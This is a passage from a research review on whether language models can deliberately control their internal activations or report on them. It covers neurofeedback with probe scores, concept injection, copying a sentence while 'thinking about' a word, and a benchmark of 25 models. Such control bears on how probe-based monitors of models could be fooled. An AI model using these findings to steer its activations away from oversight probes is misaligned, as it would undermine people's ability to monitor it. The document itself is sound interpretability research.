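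Steps 2 and 3 are plausible, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* offers no direct evidence for them. One could test them by measuring the shift at each token. If the model has prepared a sentence about helping a neighbour and the inserted sentence begins "I stole", the prepared sentence no longer fits, so a shift that came from it should be largest at the start and then fade. Li and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole sentence, which would hide this pattern. Even a shift that lasted to the end wouldn't refute the planning explanation, since the model might keep preparing to say something moral as soon as the inserted words allowed it.

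Step 4 removes the evidence that the model used privileged information to produce the shift, but not the shift itself. As Baldelli and colleagues point out, the objection offers a possible explanation of the earlier results but doesn't prove that explanation correct.

### One sentence for fifty turns

In the new test, the prompt announces a "score maximization game" and tells the model to output only a given sentence. The sentence the model should be planning is then the one it writes, which removes the mismatch that steps 2 and 3 rely on. The conversation also contains no labelled examples, so a reader can't tell what the score measures.

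After each reply, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the sentence's tokens at one layer and fed the average to a probe. The probe gave a probability $p$ that the sentence had label 1, which meant positive, morally acceptable or true, depending on the dataset. They turned this probability into a score in three ways:

- Feedback that rewarded label 1 used $s_1 = \lfloor 100p \rfloor$, the probability as a percentage, rounded down.
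- Feedback that rewarded label 0 used $s_0 = 100 - s_1$.
- Random feedback used a whole number drawn from 0 to 100, whatever the activations were.

For example, if $p$ is 0.637, the model receives a score of 63 under the first rule and 37 under the second. It then repeats the sentence and gets a new score, continuing for 50 turns. A model that can use the scores to control its activations should raise $p$ when the feedback rewards label 1 and lower it when the feedback rewards label 0.

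After every turn, the researchers also asked the model whether the sentence was positive or negative, or the equivalent question for the other datasets. They left these questions and answers out of the main conversation, where they could have influenced later turns.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They used 256 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 256 from the ETHICS dataset and 245 from a set of true and false statements. They ran every sentence under all three kinds of feedback, at the same five relative depths that Li and colleagues used.

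The probes were trained on activations from models that were repeating sentences and receiving random scores, so that the training conditions resembled the test. On held-out sentences they were right 73.1 per cent of the time on average, and they did best in the middle layers. A probe that performs poorly still defines a direction along which a model could move its activations, but that direction is less closely related to sentiment or truth. In the earlier experiment, directions without a clear meaning were harder to control.

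The researchers told the models to reproduce a given sentence instead of prefilling it. The models reproduced it word for word in 93.7 per cent of their replies. The lowest rate was 87.8 per cent, for Llama-3.1-70B on the true and false statements. In the other replies the wording changed, which can itself change a score, so the text was slightly less controlled than it would have been with prefilling.

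### Small effects and a common drift

On the sentiment data at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over the 50 turns under all three kinds of feedback. The models also became more likely to call the sentence positive. Researchers who used only the feedback rewarding label 1 could easily have mistaken this drift for control. Under the opposite feedback, a rising probe output lowers the score, so the models drifted the wrong way for dozens of turns while their falling scores appeared in the conversation.

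The main comparison was therefore between the two opposite kinds of feedback at the last turn. With three datasets, four models, five layers and two measures (the probe's output and the model's own answer), there were 120 tests. The researchers corrected for this number with a procedure that keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5 per cent. In 45 tests, the difference was significant and in the instructed direction:

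| Model | Sentiment | Morality | True or false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
| All models | 24 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 45 of 120 |

The probe's output accounts for 24 of these results and the models' answers for 21. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same series, unlike in the earlier experiment.

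All the effects were below 0.5. For the probe's output, the measure was Cohen's *d*. For the answers, it was Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of sentences that the model assigned to label 1 under the two kinds of feedback. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.5 small, but an *h* of 0.49 would mean, for example, a rise from 50 to about 74 per cent. Small effects can reach statistical significance because each test compared the same sentences under both kinds of feedback.

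*In-Context Neurofeedback* summarises these results differently in two versions of its abstract. In the version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML, the models "do not demonstrate control". In the full paper, the phrase is "reliable control", which fits the 45 significant results better.

### Whether the significant results are control

The p-values suggest that the score history affects the activations but often moves them in the wrong direction, so the 45 results may not reflect weak or patchy control. Each test could detect only a difference in the instructed direction, so a p-value close to 1 means that the activations moved clearly the other way. At least 11 of the 60 tests on the probe's output have p-values above 0.99, and chance alone would produce fewer than one.

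On the true and false statements, three of the six significant results for the probe's output come from the first layer. The model has completed only one round of attention by then, so it has had little chance to apply a strategy learned by trial and error. These results seem more likely to be a direct side effect of the digits in the conversation.

The sentiment results may have a similar cause. The probe's output drifts upwards whichever label is rewarded, so scores rise when the feedback rewards label 1 and fall when the feedback is reversed. The first conversation is then about a game that is going well, and the second about one that is going badly. If that mood affects the activations on a neutral sentence, they will be more positive in the first conversation, as they would be if the model were controlling them. The models' answers could have the same explanation, since a sentence that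 keeps getting high scores may look more positive to the model.

The researchers call success on their task a sufficient condition for privileged control, meaning that a model could not succeed without such control. This holds only if the score history can't move the activations in the rewarded direction in some simpler way, but it might do so, at least for sentiment.

The choice of sentences could also help explain the stronger sentiment results. The researchers picked neutral sentences for this dataset so that the probe's output could move either way. The other datasets label every sentence as one of two classes, and a probe output that is already close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to a change in the activations. For example, a hypothetical shift that raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.55 for a neutral sentence would raise it only from 0.980 to 0.984 for a sentence near the top of the scale. The displayed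 score would then stay at 98, so the model would get no feedback about the change.

### What a failure can mean

The researchers also say that failure on this task would not show that a model lacks the ability, mainly because the task combines two demands. The model has to discover which direction the score tracks and then move its activations along it. A model that can do the second might still fail because it never found the direction.

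The scoring rule is harder to discover here than in the earlier experiment, where many directions already fitted the labels. A session supplies at most 50 scores, while Li and colleagues gave their models up to 256 examples built from different sentences, with widely varying activations. Here the sentence is the same every turn, so its activations differ only because the preceding conversation has changed.

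Trial and error also needs some variation between trials. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Random sampling would not have helped much, because it affects a transformer's later computation only through the words it picks, and here the words were fixed. A person in a neurofeedback study can think of a beach on one trial and a birthday on the next. A model could explore in a comparable way only if the scores changed how it processed the same sentence, and nothing in the prompt suggested what to try.

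In a further experiment, the prompt also stated that each score came from a trained probe applied to the model's internal activations. This did not help. Of 120 tests, 38 were significant, compared with 45 before, and *d* never exceeded 0.25. The researchers infer that the hidden scoring rule is not why the models struggle. That goes too far, because the new prompt still didn't mention sentiment, morality or truth. It described what kind of thing the score measured but not which direction to move in. Experiments that name the target avoid this problem, but they drop the requirement that an observer can't infer the target.

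*In-Context Neurofeedback* also answers the objection that fixing the text may be unfair because it could leave the model no freedom to change anything. First, if the text did fully determine the activations, that would itself show that models could not control them independently. Second, participants in human studies look at the same picture on every trial and still learn to change their brain activity. Third, Li and colleagues also fixed the text and still reported control.

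The first and third replies are convincing, since the same words can have different activations in different conversations. The comparison with people is weaker, because a person can think about something else while looking at a face, whereas a network has the same number of layers for each token whether or not it has anything else to compute.

### A fixed sentence in ten newer models

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence test with ten open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. They prefilled the sentence at every turn so the wording could not vary. For each of the 42 scores, they ran each of 40 sentences for 30 turns, once with an instruction to raise the score and once with an instruction to lower it.

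To remove drift, they compared every session with others in which the displayed scores were random. Their measure is

$$(\text{real} - \text{random})_{\text{raise}} - (\text{real} - \text{random})_{\text{lower}}$$

In an invented example, when the model is told to raise the score, the true score at the last turn averages 52 with real feedback and 51 with random feedback. When it is told to lower the score, the averages are 50 and 51. The differences between real and random feedback are 1 and −1, so the measure is 1 − (−1) = 2 points. The subtraction cancels any effect that real feedback has regardless of the instruction.

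Three models showed an effect by the last turn. Qwen3.5-27B reached 1.8 points, Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4. The other seven, including Qwen3-32B, stayed within 0.2 points of zero. In Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted. Most of it was at 66 per cent relative depth, with very little at 33 per cent.

These results are better evidence of control than the 45 significant tests. A reaction to winning or losing could still affect a sentiment score, but only two of the 42 scores measured sentiment, and most had no obvious meaning. Planning a different sentence can't explain the effect either, since the instruction named the sentence that followed. The remaining concern is that real scores change gradually from turn to turn while random ones vary abruptly, and Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores act differently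 under the two instructions. Human studies often use sham feedback instead, showing one participant scores recorded from another. The researchers considered replaying scores from a session with a different sentence, but the choice of sentence would have been arbitrary.

The effect is also tiny. The gap between the two directions is only 1.8 points, whereas Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores by 11 points in a single direction when it wrote its own sentences.

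In half of the sessions, the prompt described how the score was computed. The description made no difference to the two Qwen models, while Gemma-4-31B showed its effect at the last turn only when the prompt included a description. This is some evidence that discovering the target is not the only obstacle. But many of the descriptions were of little practical use. For example, stating that the score depends on "a fixed direction lying among principal components 200 to 1000" doesn't identify the direction.

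### Causal tests of self-report

Researchers have also tested privileged access by directly changing a model's activations and checking whether its reports change. A reader of the conversation can't detect the change because the text is the same either way. These experiments test reporting, not control, because the researcher changes the activations and the model only has to answer a question.

In the belief test from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, the models gave a rating of low, middle or high for how strongly their activations represented each of two competing answers, such as Paris and New York for the capital of France. When the researchers injected an activation that encoded the false answer, Gemma-3-27B rated that answer "high" 47 per cent of the time on factual questions, up from 17 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B also changed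 its ratings on factual questions, but not on questions about what a pronoun refers to, where its accuracy was close to chance even without an injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected concept vectors for 821 words into two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models rarely named the right concept, with rates of at most 13.9 per cent for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time.

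Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is. In another test, on Qwen, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. This suggests that many of its correct answers came from the vector pushing the output towards the word rather than from recognition.

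Even the detection result depends heavily on the question. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of the settings where it reported injections in itself more often, it also claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported an injection in itself.

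If models can usually tell only that their activations are unusual, that might help explain why neurofeedback with a hidden target is so hard. To raise the score deliberately, a model needs information about where its activations lie along one particular direction, and a general sense that something has changed would not provide it. The comparison is uncertain, though, because injecting a vector changes a network's activations far more than repeating a sentence does.

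## Thinking about a word while copying an unrelated sentence

In a simpler test, the prompt names the target, so the model doesn't have to discover it from scores. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, then checked whether the activations on the copied sentence had moved towards that word. Lindsey first published the results in 2025, and another team repeated the test in 14 open models in July 2026.

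Success in this test is no evidence of privileged access, because the prompt reveals the target. The test addresses the narrower question of whether an instruction can move the activations while the words stay fixed. Its results on that question are much clearer than those from hidden scores, where Baldelli and colleagues found no control in seven of ten models.

### The copying task

In a typical prompt, Lindsey tells the model to write "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and adds, "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else." The comparison prompt is the same except that the instruction begins with "Don't think". Lindsey drew the sentences at random from a list of 50 and the words from another list of 50, which ranged from "bread" and "milk" to "secrecy" and "algorithms".

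Lindsey computed a concept vector for each word, with 100 baseline words for the subtraction, and compared it with the residual stream on every token of the copied sentence, at layers spread evenly through the network. The measure was cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the concept vector and the bars denote length. The cosine is the activation's projection onto the direction of $v$ divided by the activation's length, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The invented activation (3, 1, −2) from earlier has a projection of 2.6 onto (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its length is √14, or about 3.74, which gives a cosine of about 0.69. Doubling every number in the activation would double the projection but leave the cosine unchanged.

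Lindsey also calculated the cosine with the vectors of 100 control words unrelated to the prompt, such as "islands" and "cathedrals".

### Results in the Claude models

In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds through the network, the activations on the copied sentence had a clear component along the "aquariums" vector when the prompt said to think about aquariums. When the prompt said not to, the component was much smaller but still slightly above zero. The general result was the same for other words and sentences, with a lot of variation.

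The effect also varied within a sentence, peaking sharply on some tokens. Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in where the peaks fell. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found one in a larger study of 25 open models, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, which also tested graded and timed control. The effect was strongest on punctuation and on words like "the" and "a". They suggest that copying a content word correctly uses up much of what the activations can hold at that position, while copying a comma leaves more room.

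Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. In all of them, the word's representation was above the baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and stronger than when it was told not to. This difference in strength usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the final layers. It was typically larger in older and less capable models.

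That last result is surprising, because Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's other experiments, such as noticing an injected concept. If controlling activations and reporting on them relied on one general ability, we would expect the same models to lead in both. Lindsey thinks the mechanisms are probably very different, and that control may not require introspective awareness.

An incentive worked about as well as an instruction. Lindsey replaced the direct request with a condition: "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded." The opposite version promised punishment. In other pairs of prompts, thinking about the word would make the user happy or sad, or lead the user to donate to a charity or to terrorist organisations. In Opus 4.1, the gaps between the positive and negative versions were very similar to the gap between "think" and "don't think".

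The copying task also weakens the objection that the model is preparing to write a different sentence, because the prompt specifies the exact sentence to write and allows nothing else. Lindsey concedes that this doesn't fully answer the objection, since a model told to think about aquariums may still be partly preparing to talk about them.

### Fourteen open models

The replication used the same 50 words and 50 sentences, with the sentence prefilled. It tested models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, and Tulu 3, a set of assistants built on the Llama 3.1 base models. Tulu 3's developers also released the intermediate versions from each stage of instruction tuning.

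According to the replicators, Lindsey's comparisons across layers measured the representation against a cosine of zero, the value for two vectors at right angles. Activations are rarely at exact right angles to an unrelated concept vector, so a small positive value could be accidental. The replicators therefore calculated cosines with the vectors of unrelated words, such as "umbrella", and used the range that covered 95 per cent of them as a stricter baseline.

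Gemma needed a further correction because a few of the numbers in its residual stream are far larger than the rest and dominate both the vector's length and its cosine with any other vector. The replicators estimated the average activation from 50 copying prompts that didn't mention a word to think about, and subtracted it before computing the cosine. Without this step, the Gemma results were very noisy.

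All 14 models represented the word above this baseline under "think". Under "don't think", the values were close to the baseline and often slightly positive. The gap between the two conditions generally emerged in the second half of the layers, as it had in Claude, although the depth varied by model family. Incentives produced a somewhat smaller gap than direct instructions. Prompts from a study by Gurnee and colleagues, which told the model to concentrate on the word or called the word irrelevant, also gave no more control than the original wording.

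Comparing models of different sizes takes some care, because a cosine gap of 0.1 may be large in one model and ordinary in another. For each word, the replicators found the layer with the largest average gap and divided that gap by its standard deviation across the 50 sentences:

$$g_w = \frac{\text{mean over sentences of } (c_{\text{think}} - c_{\text{don't}})}{\text{standard deviation over sentences of } (c_{\text{think}} - c_{\text{don't}})}$$

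The replicators then averaged $g_w$ over the 50 words. Because $c$ is the cosine for a single sentence, the measure compares each sentence with itself, unlike *d* in the neurofeedback experiment. They searched for the peak at the same 19 relative depths in every model. Otherwise, deeper models would have more layers to choose from, and the largest of many noisy values tends to be higher than the largest of a few.

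This measure showed no clear trend with model size in the Qwen or Gemma families, but each family has only a few models, so a modest trend could have gone unnoticed. In the Tulu models, a training stage called direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, reduced the gap at both sizes tested. This effect may be specific to the Tulu family.

Control showed no trend with model size here, whereas the larger Llama 3 models had stronger control in the labelled-example experiment. Because the two experiments used different models, targets and measures, this contrast only weakly supports the suspicion that the larger models did better there because they interpreted the labels better. That advantage would disappear in a task that simply names the word.

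### Representations that fade and representations that persist

By the final layer, the representation of the word had fallen back to the baseline in Opus 4.1 but was still above it in the Claude 3 models. Lindsey calls the fading representation "silent" and compares the persisting one to a "motor impulse", as if the older models were close to saying the word.

The replicators found both representations that faded and ones that persisted in open models. Fading was clearest in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen models they tested. Some of the smaller Qwen models and Gemma models showed a much smaller drop near the final layer, and no version of Tulu showed fading. Whether a representation fades also depends on the word. In Qwen3-14B, the representation of "mirrors" faded by the final layer, while that of "denim" persisted.

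Lindsey suggests that a more capable model may be more confident about the next token, and that its prediction outweighs everything else in the last layers. This could happen without any layer erasing the word. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 and a projection of 2 onto the word's direction, giving a cosine of 0.2. If the last layers add a large component for the next token at right angles to that direction, increasing the length to 40, the projection is still 2 but the cosine drops to 0.05. Transformers usually rescale the vector to a standard length before computing the next-token scores, so the word would also have less influence on those scores.

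To test this explanation, the replicators used the logit lens to find the layer at which the correct next token became probable, and compared it with the layer at which each word's representation declined. The token usually became probable before the representation declined, as the explanation requires. But the correlation between the two layers across words was only weakly positive, and it was statistically significant in only two models.

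This is a fairly weak test of the idea, because a correlation is hard to detect when one of the quantities barely varies. The timing of the decline varied between words by 4.5 to 16.4 layers, depending on the model, but the timing of confidence varied by at most 3.8 layers. This small variation is expected, since every word went with the same 50 sentences and the thinking word has little effect on how predictable the next token of a copied sentence is. The broad explanation remains possible, but confidence alone can't account for the large differences between words in the same model.

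A representation can persist to the final layer without showing up in the text. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the whole correct sentence a high probability under both instructions, even when the word's representation peaked in the final layers. The Tulu models gave it a lower probability, mostly because they often predicted a quotation mark at the start of the copy.

Copying is so predictable that a considerable push towards another word may make no visible difference. Suppose the correct next token has a score of 20 and "aquariums" has a score of 2, making "aquariums" about 15 billionths as likely. Raising its score to 6 would make it about 55 times as likely as before, but still less than a millionth as likely as the correct token. The evidence therefore does not fully support the comparison with a motor impulse. A persisting representation could influence the next word, but it hardly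 ever did in this task.

Copying suffered only at the last token of the sentence, which the replicators left out of their main comparison. Under the "think" instruction, all the models often assigned a high probability to a comma or something similar instead of the correct ending, as though the sentence were going to continue. If the models had been writing freely, they might have added a remark about the word. Other explanations are possible, but the result is consistent with Lindsey's concern that the instruction makes a model prepare to talk about the word.

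Even if the word's representation fades by the final layer, it could still affect later text, because the model can use activations from the middle layers when it processes later tokens. An experiment that stops at the end of the copied sentence cannot test for this effect.

### How much is mere mention

The prompt contains the word "aquariums", and attention heads can carry traces of it to every later token. Some representation of the word should therefore appear on the copied sentence even if the model ignored the instruction. Lindsey finds this part of the result unsurprising for the same reason.

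The "think" and "don't think" prompts both contain the word, so mentioning it can't by itself explain the gap between them. But another simple difference might, such as positive or negative language near the word. Lindsey tested this with pairs of prompts that mention the word in an affirmative or a negative phrase without asking the model to think about it. The replicators used the same pairs.

| Pair of prompts | Where the pair differs | Gap |
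|---|---|---|
| Think / don't think about aquariums | Before the word | Clear in every model |
| If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded / punished | After the word | Similar in Opus 4.1, somewhat smaller in open models |
| There is such thing / no such thing as aquariums | Before the word | Much smaller or absent |
| I often / don't often think about aquariums | Before the word | Much smaller or absent |
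| If I think about aquariums, you will be rewarded / punished | After the word | Much smaller or absent |

The last pair is the most informative because it differs from the successful reward prompts mainly in using "I" instead of "you". It includes the same promise of a reward or punishment, but the gap is much smaller, so a pleasant or unpleasant word near "aquariums" isn't enough. The effect depends on whether the prompt gives the model itself a reason to think about the word.

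These comparisons measure the gap between two versions of a prompt. They don't measure how much a neutral mention of the word raises its representation in both versions, which requires a comparison with prompts that never mention the word. Kowalski and colleagues included such a baseline by asking models only to copy the sentence. They had the models generate the copy themselves and discarded any attempt that strayed too far from the original.

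In most of the 25 models, "do not think" brought the word's projection down to about the level it had when the prompt never mentioned the word. In Gemma 3 27B, "think" raised the projection by about 6 standard deviations at the best layer, while "do not think" kept it close to the baseline at every layer. On this measure, almost all of the gap between the two instructions comes from "think" raising the projection.

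The choice of measure matters here, because Lindsey and the replicators found that the word often remained slightly above their baselines under "don't think". Kowalski and colleagues used raw projections instead of cosines. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine with the forbidden word was above the no-mention level, but the activations were also shorter, which brought the projection back down. Since each layer of a transformer usually rescales its input before using it, the cosine is probably the better guide to what later layers can detect. A small trace of the forbidden word therefore probably remains, at least in this model.

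A related experiment shows that the gap is specific to the named concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, which accepts images as well as text, a picture of an object and had it write the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a" followed by the object's name. The prompt told the model either to imagine a different object or not to think about that object. From layer 37 to layer 61 of 62, the activations were closer to the different object's concept vector when the model was told to imagine it than when it was told not to think about it, for 95 to 99 per cent of the 150 concepts.

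For an unrelated concept that the prompt did not mention, "imagine" came out ahead in only 35 to 59 per cent of cases, so it had no consistent advantage. A general change in the activations, such as a shift towards vivid or concrete language, would have affected the unrelated concepts too. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also built concept vectors from pictures instead of words. "Imagine" still came out ahead for 85 to 93 per cent of concepts between layers 37 and 53, so the effect isn't limited to vectors derived from text about the object.

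The amount of information about a forbidden word that remains in the activations seems rather different when the model writes freely instead of copying a sentence. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to write about a scene while avoiding a concept, and trained probes to recover the concept from the activations. (The title refers to a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more.) When they averaged activations over all token positions, the forbidden concept was far easier to recover than one the prompt had never mentioned, and almost as easy as one the model was free to discuss.

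But that average seems to include the prompt, which contains the forbidden word. When Ramnauth and Scassellati used only the last token, the probe's output was at most 0.278 higher for a forbidden concept than for an absent one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference peaked at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers, while a concept the model was free to discuss stayed easy to recover. This pattern fits the copying results well. Early layers encode the word's presence in the prompt, and the distinction between wanted and unwanted words develops in later layers.

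### Attention tagging

Lindsey proposes a simple mechanism for the gap, in which the instruction changes how strongly later tokens attend to the word. An attention head decides how much to take from each earlier token by comparing two short vectors. The current token *i* supplies a query $q_i$, and each available token *j* supplies a key $k_j$. The share of attention that *i* gives to *j* is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

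where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. A larger match between query and key means a larger share.

Under this proposal, the network computes how much attention a word or sentence should get and records the result as a tag, a component added to the keys along a particular direction. Suppose a head can attend to 30 tokens, and the word "aquariums" has a match of 1 after division by √*d* while the other 29 tokens have a match of 0. The word then gets about 9 per cent of the attention. If "think" adds 2 to its match, the share rises to 41 per cent, and if "don't think" subtracts 2, it falls to about 1 per cent. The larger the share, the more of the word's representation the head copies to the sentence being written.

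Lindsey suspects that this machinery developed for ordinary requests to talk about a topic, and that "think about" merely triggers it. If so, much of what looks like silent thought may be an early stage of preparing to speak, interrupted by the instruction to write only the sentence. The extra comma at the end of the copied sentences would fit this account.

The reward prompts limit where such a tag could be. In "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", the reward comes after the word. Tokens can't receive information from later tokens, so the keys on "aquariums" are the same whether the prompt ends in "rewarded" or "punished", and a tag on the word itself can't explain the gap between the two prompts. Later tokens might have gathered the word's meaning and carried the tag, or the copied sentence might have produced different queries. Both explanations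 fit the general idea, but would require at least two steps of attention.

The replicators think attention tagging explains the effect better than metacognition does. They reason that models with well under a billion parameters are unlikely to monitor and regulate their own processing, yet these models show the effect, and it doesn't clearly grow with size. Tagging only requires a model to recognize what an instruction is about and attend to it, which even very small assistants do.

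I find no strong reason to need more than that, but the absence of a size trend is indirect evidence.

This result counts against metacognition only if metacognition requires a large model, which nobody has established. The pronoun comparison also shows that the mechanism responds to whom the prompt addresses, so it can't just be a reaction to pleasant words, though ordinary instruction-following could still explain it.

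Confirming the explanation would take an analysis of attention circuits, as the replicators say, but neither they nor Lindsey traced the attention heads in this task.

The closest evidence comes from tasks in which a model must avoid mentioning a word. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that Llama-3.1-8B attended slightly less to a concept, on average, when the prompt forbade it than when the model was free to discuss it, as tagging would predict. But some heads in the middle layers, most clearly one in layer 14, attended more to the forbidden concept. Such heads might help the model check that it is avoiding the word, in which case more attention wouldn't always mean a stronger push towards it. They measured only attention, so their results can't show what the heads contributed.

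In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) disabled attention heads one at a time after an instruction such as "do not mention X". Typically, 15 to 20 heads out of more than 1,000 accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rise in the forbidden word's probability. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads around layers 12 to 17. This is causal evidence that a small set of heads can determine how a model handles a forbidden word. However, this experiment measured the probability of producing the word, whereas the copying experiments measure the word's representation while the model writes an unrelated sentence, so the same heads may not be responsible for both.

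The reward and punishment prompts would allow a direct test because they differ in only one word near the end. A researcher could run both prompts with the same copied sentence, find the attention heads that carry the target word's representation to that sentence, and swap their keys between the two runs. If the gap between the runs reversed, the tag would be in the keys, as Lindsey proposes. If it reversed only after swapping queries, the instruction would be changing the copied sentence's queries instead. Disabling the same heads should also shrink the gap without disrupting the copying.

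## A benchmark of 25 open models for strength, timing and layer

Telling a model to think about a word can strengthen its representation of that word. Kowalski and colleagues adapted Lindsey's copying task to find out whether models can control the representation more precisely, by setting its strength, limiting it to part of a sentence or confining it to one layer. They tested 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters, using 50 neutral sentences and 10 of Lindsey's words, including "bread", "denim" and "volcanoes".

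The team first described the results in a forum post, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, to collect comments. They released the full study as a preprint in August 2026. The preprint lists no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed.

### Six measures of control

Each model gets six scores:

| Measure | Instruction | What the score compares | Range in the 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
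| Engage | Think about bread | The projection with and without the instruction | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Suppress | Do not think about bread | How far the projection falls below its level without any instruction | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Think about bread at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 | The order of the levels and the order of the projections | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Think about bread only at the beginning, in the middle or at the end | The projection inside and outside that part of the sentence | −0.22 to 6.77 |
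| Coverage | Think about bread | As for Engage, but only for the type of word with the weakest effect | −0.54 to 4.03 |
| Layer Targeting | Think about bread only at layer *n* | The response at layer *n* when the prompt names that layer and when it names others | −0.035 to 0.054 |

All of these except Dial Rank use a scale called *d′* ("d-prime"). For Engage, Kowalski and colleagues average the projection over the tokens of each copied sentence, then compare the 50 sentences with and without the instruction:

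$$d' = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{think}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

*d′* divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the baseline alone, whereas Cohen's *d* pools the spread of both groups. In an invented example, four sentences have projections of 1, 2, 2 and 3 without the instruction, and 6, 8, 9 and 13 with it. The averages are 2 and 9, and the baseline standard deviation is about 0.82, so *d′* is 7 / 0.82, or about 8.6. Cohen's *d* is about 3.2, because the projections vary much more under the instruction.

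This helps explain why some scores look so large. A sentence about a crowded bus has little to do with bread, so the baseline projections may lie close together, and even a moderate shift will then give a large *d′*. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 13.96 on Engage means that its projections rose by about 14 baseline standard deviations on average, but the concept didn't necessarily dominate its activations.

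Engage and Suppress use whichever layer shows the strongest effect, so they tend to be above zero even if the instruction does nothing. Kowalski and colleagues therefore warn against treating a small score as significant.

A Suppress score near zero is also easy to misread. It means the projection is at the level it has when bread isn't mentioned, which is arguably what the instruction asks for. A model scores high only by pushing the projection well below that level. Gemma 4 31B came closest to doing so, with a score of 1.45.

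### How one weak measure lowers the overall score

Kowalski and colleagues combine the six measures into a controllability score, *S*. They first convert each measure to a value *p*, where 0.5 stands for no control and 1 for full control. For a *d′* measure with score *s*, the conversion is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2D}$$

where *D* is the score that counts as full control. For Dial Rank, *D* is 1. The overall score comes from the geometric mean of the six values:

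$$S = 2\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 p_6)^{1/6} - 1$$

A geometric mean multiplies the values and takes a root, so a high value can't fully make up for a low one. Values of 1.0 and 0.4 have the same ordinary average as two values of 0.7, but their geometric mean is about 0.63 instead of 0.7.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the six values are about 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50. Their geometric mean is 0.769, which gives an *S* of 0.538. An ordinary average would have given an *S* of about 0.59.

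The penalty is limited because a model with no control on a measure still gets 0.5 for it instead of 0. But Layer Targeting is close to zero in every model, and Suppress is low in nearly all of them. A model with zero on both and perfect results on the other four measures would get an *S* of only 0.59, so the best score, 0.538, is close to the most a model could get without those two abilities.

The scores also depend on which models were tested. For Engage, Temporal Control and Coverage, *D* is 2 per cent above the best result among the 25, so recalibrating the scale for a much stronger model would lower the other models' scores.

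### Newer models often score lower

The models came from seven families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GLM from Z.ai, Mistral Small from Mistral, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and GPT-OSS from OpenAI.

| Family | Overall scores, from older to newer generations |
|---|---|
| Llama | 3.1 8B: 0.538; 3.3 70B: 0.346; 4 Scout 109B: 0.317; 4 Maverick 400B: 0.326 |
| GLM | 4.6V 106B: 0.472; 4.7 Flash 31B: 0.423; 5.2 744B: 0.271 |
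| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 0.339; 3 235B: 0.268; 3-Coder 480B: 0.386; 3.5 4B: 0.400; 3.5 9B: 0.456; 3.5 122B: 0.292; 3.5 397B: 0.357; 3.6 27B: 0.136 |
| Gemma | 2 9B: 0.389; 3 27B: 0.351; 4 12B: 0.175; 4 31B: 0.249 |
| OLMo | 3 7B: 0.415; 3.1 32B: 0.402 |
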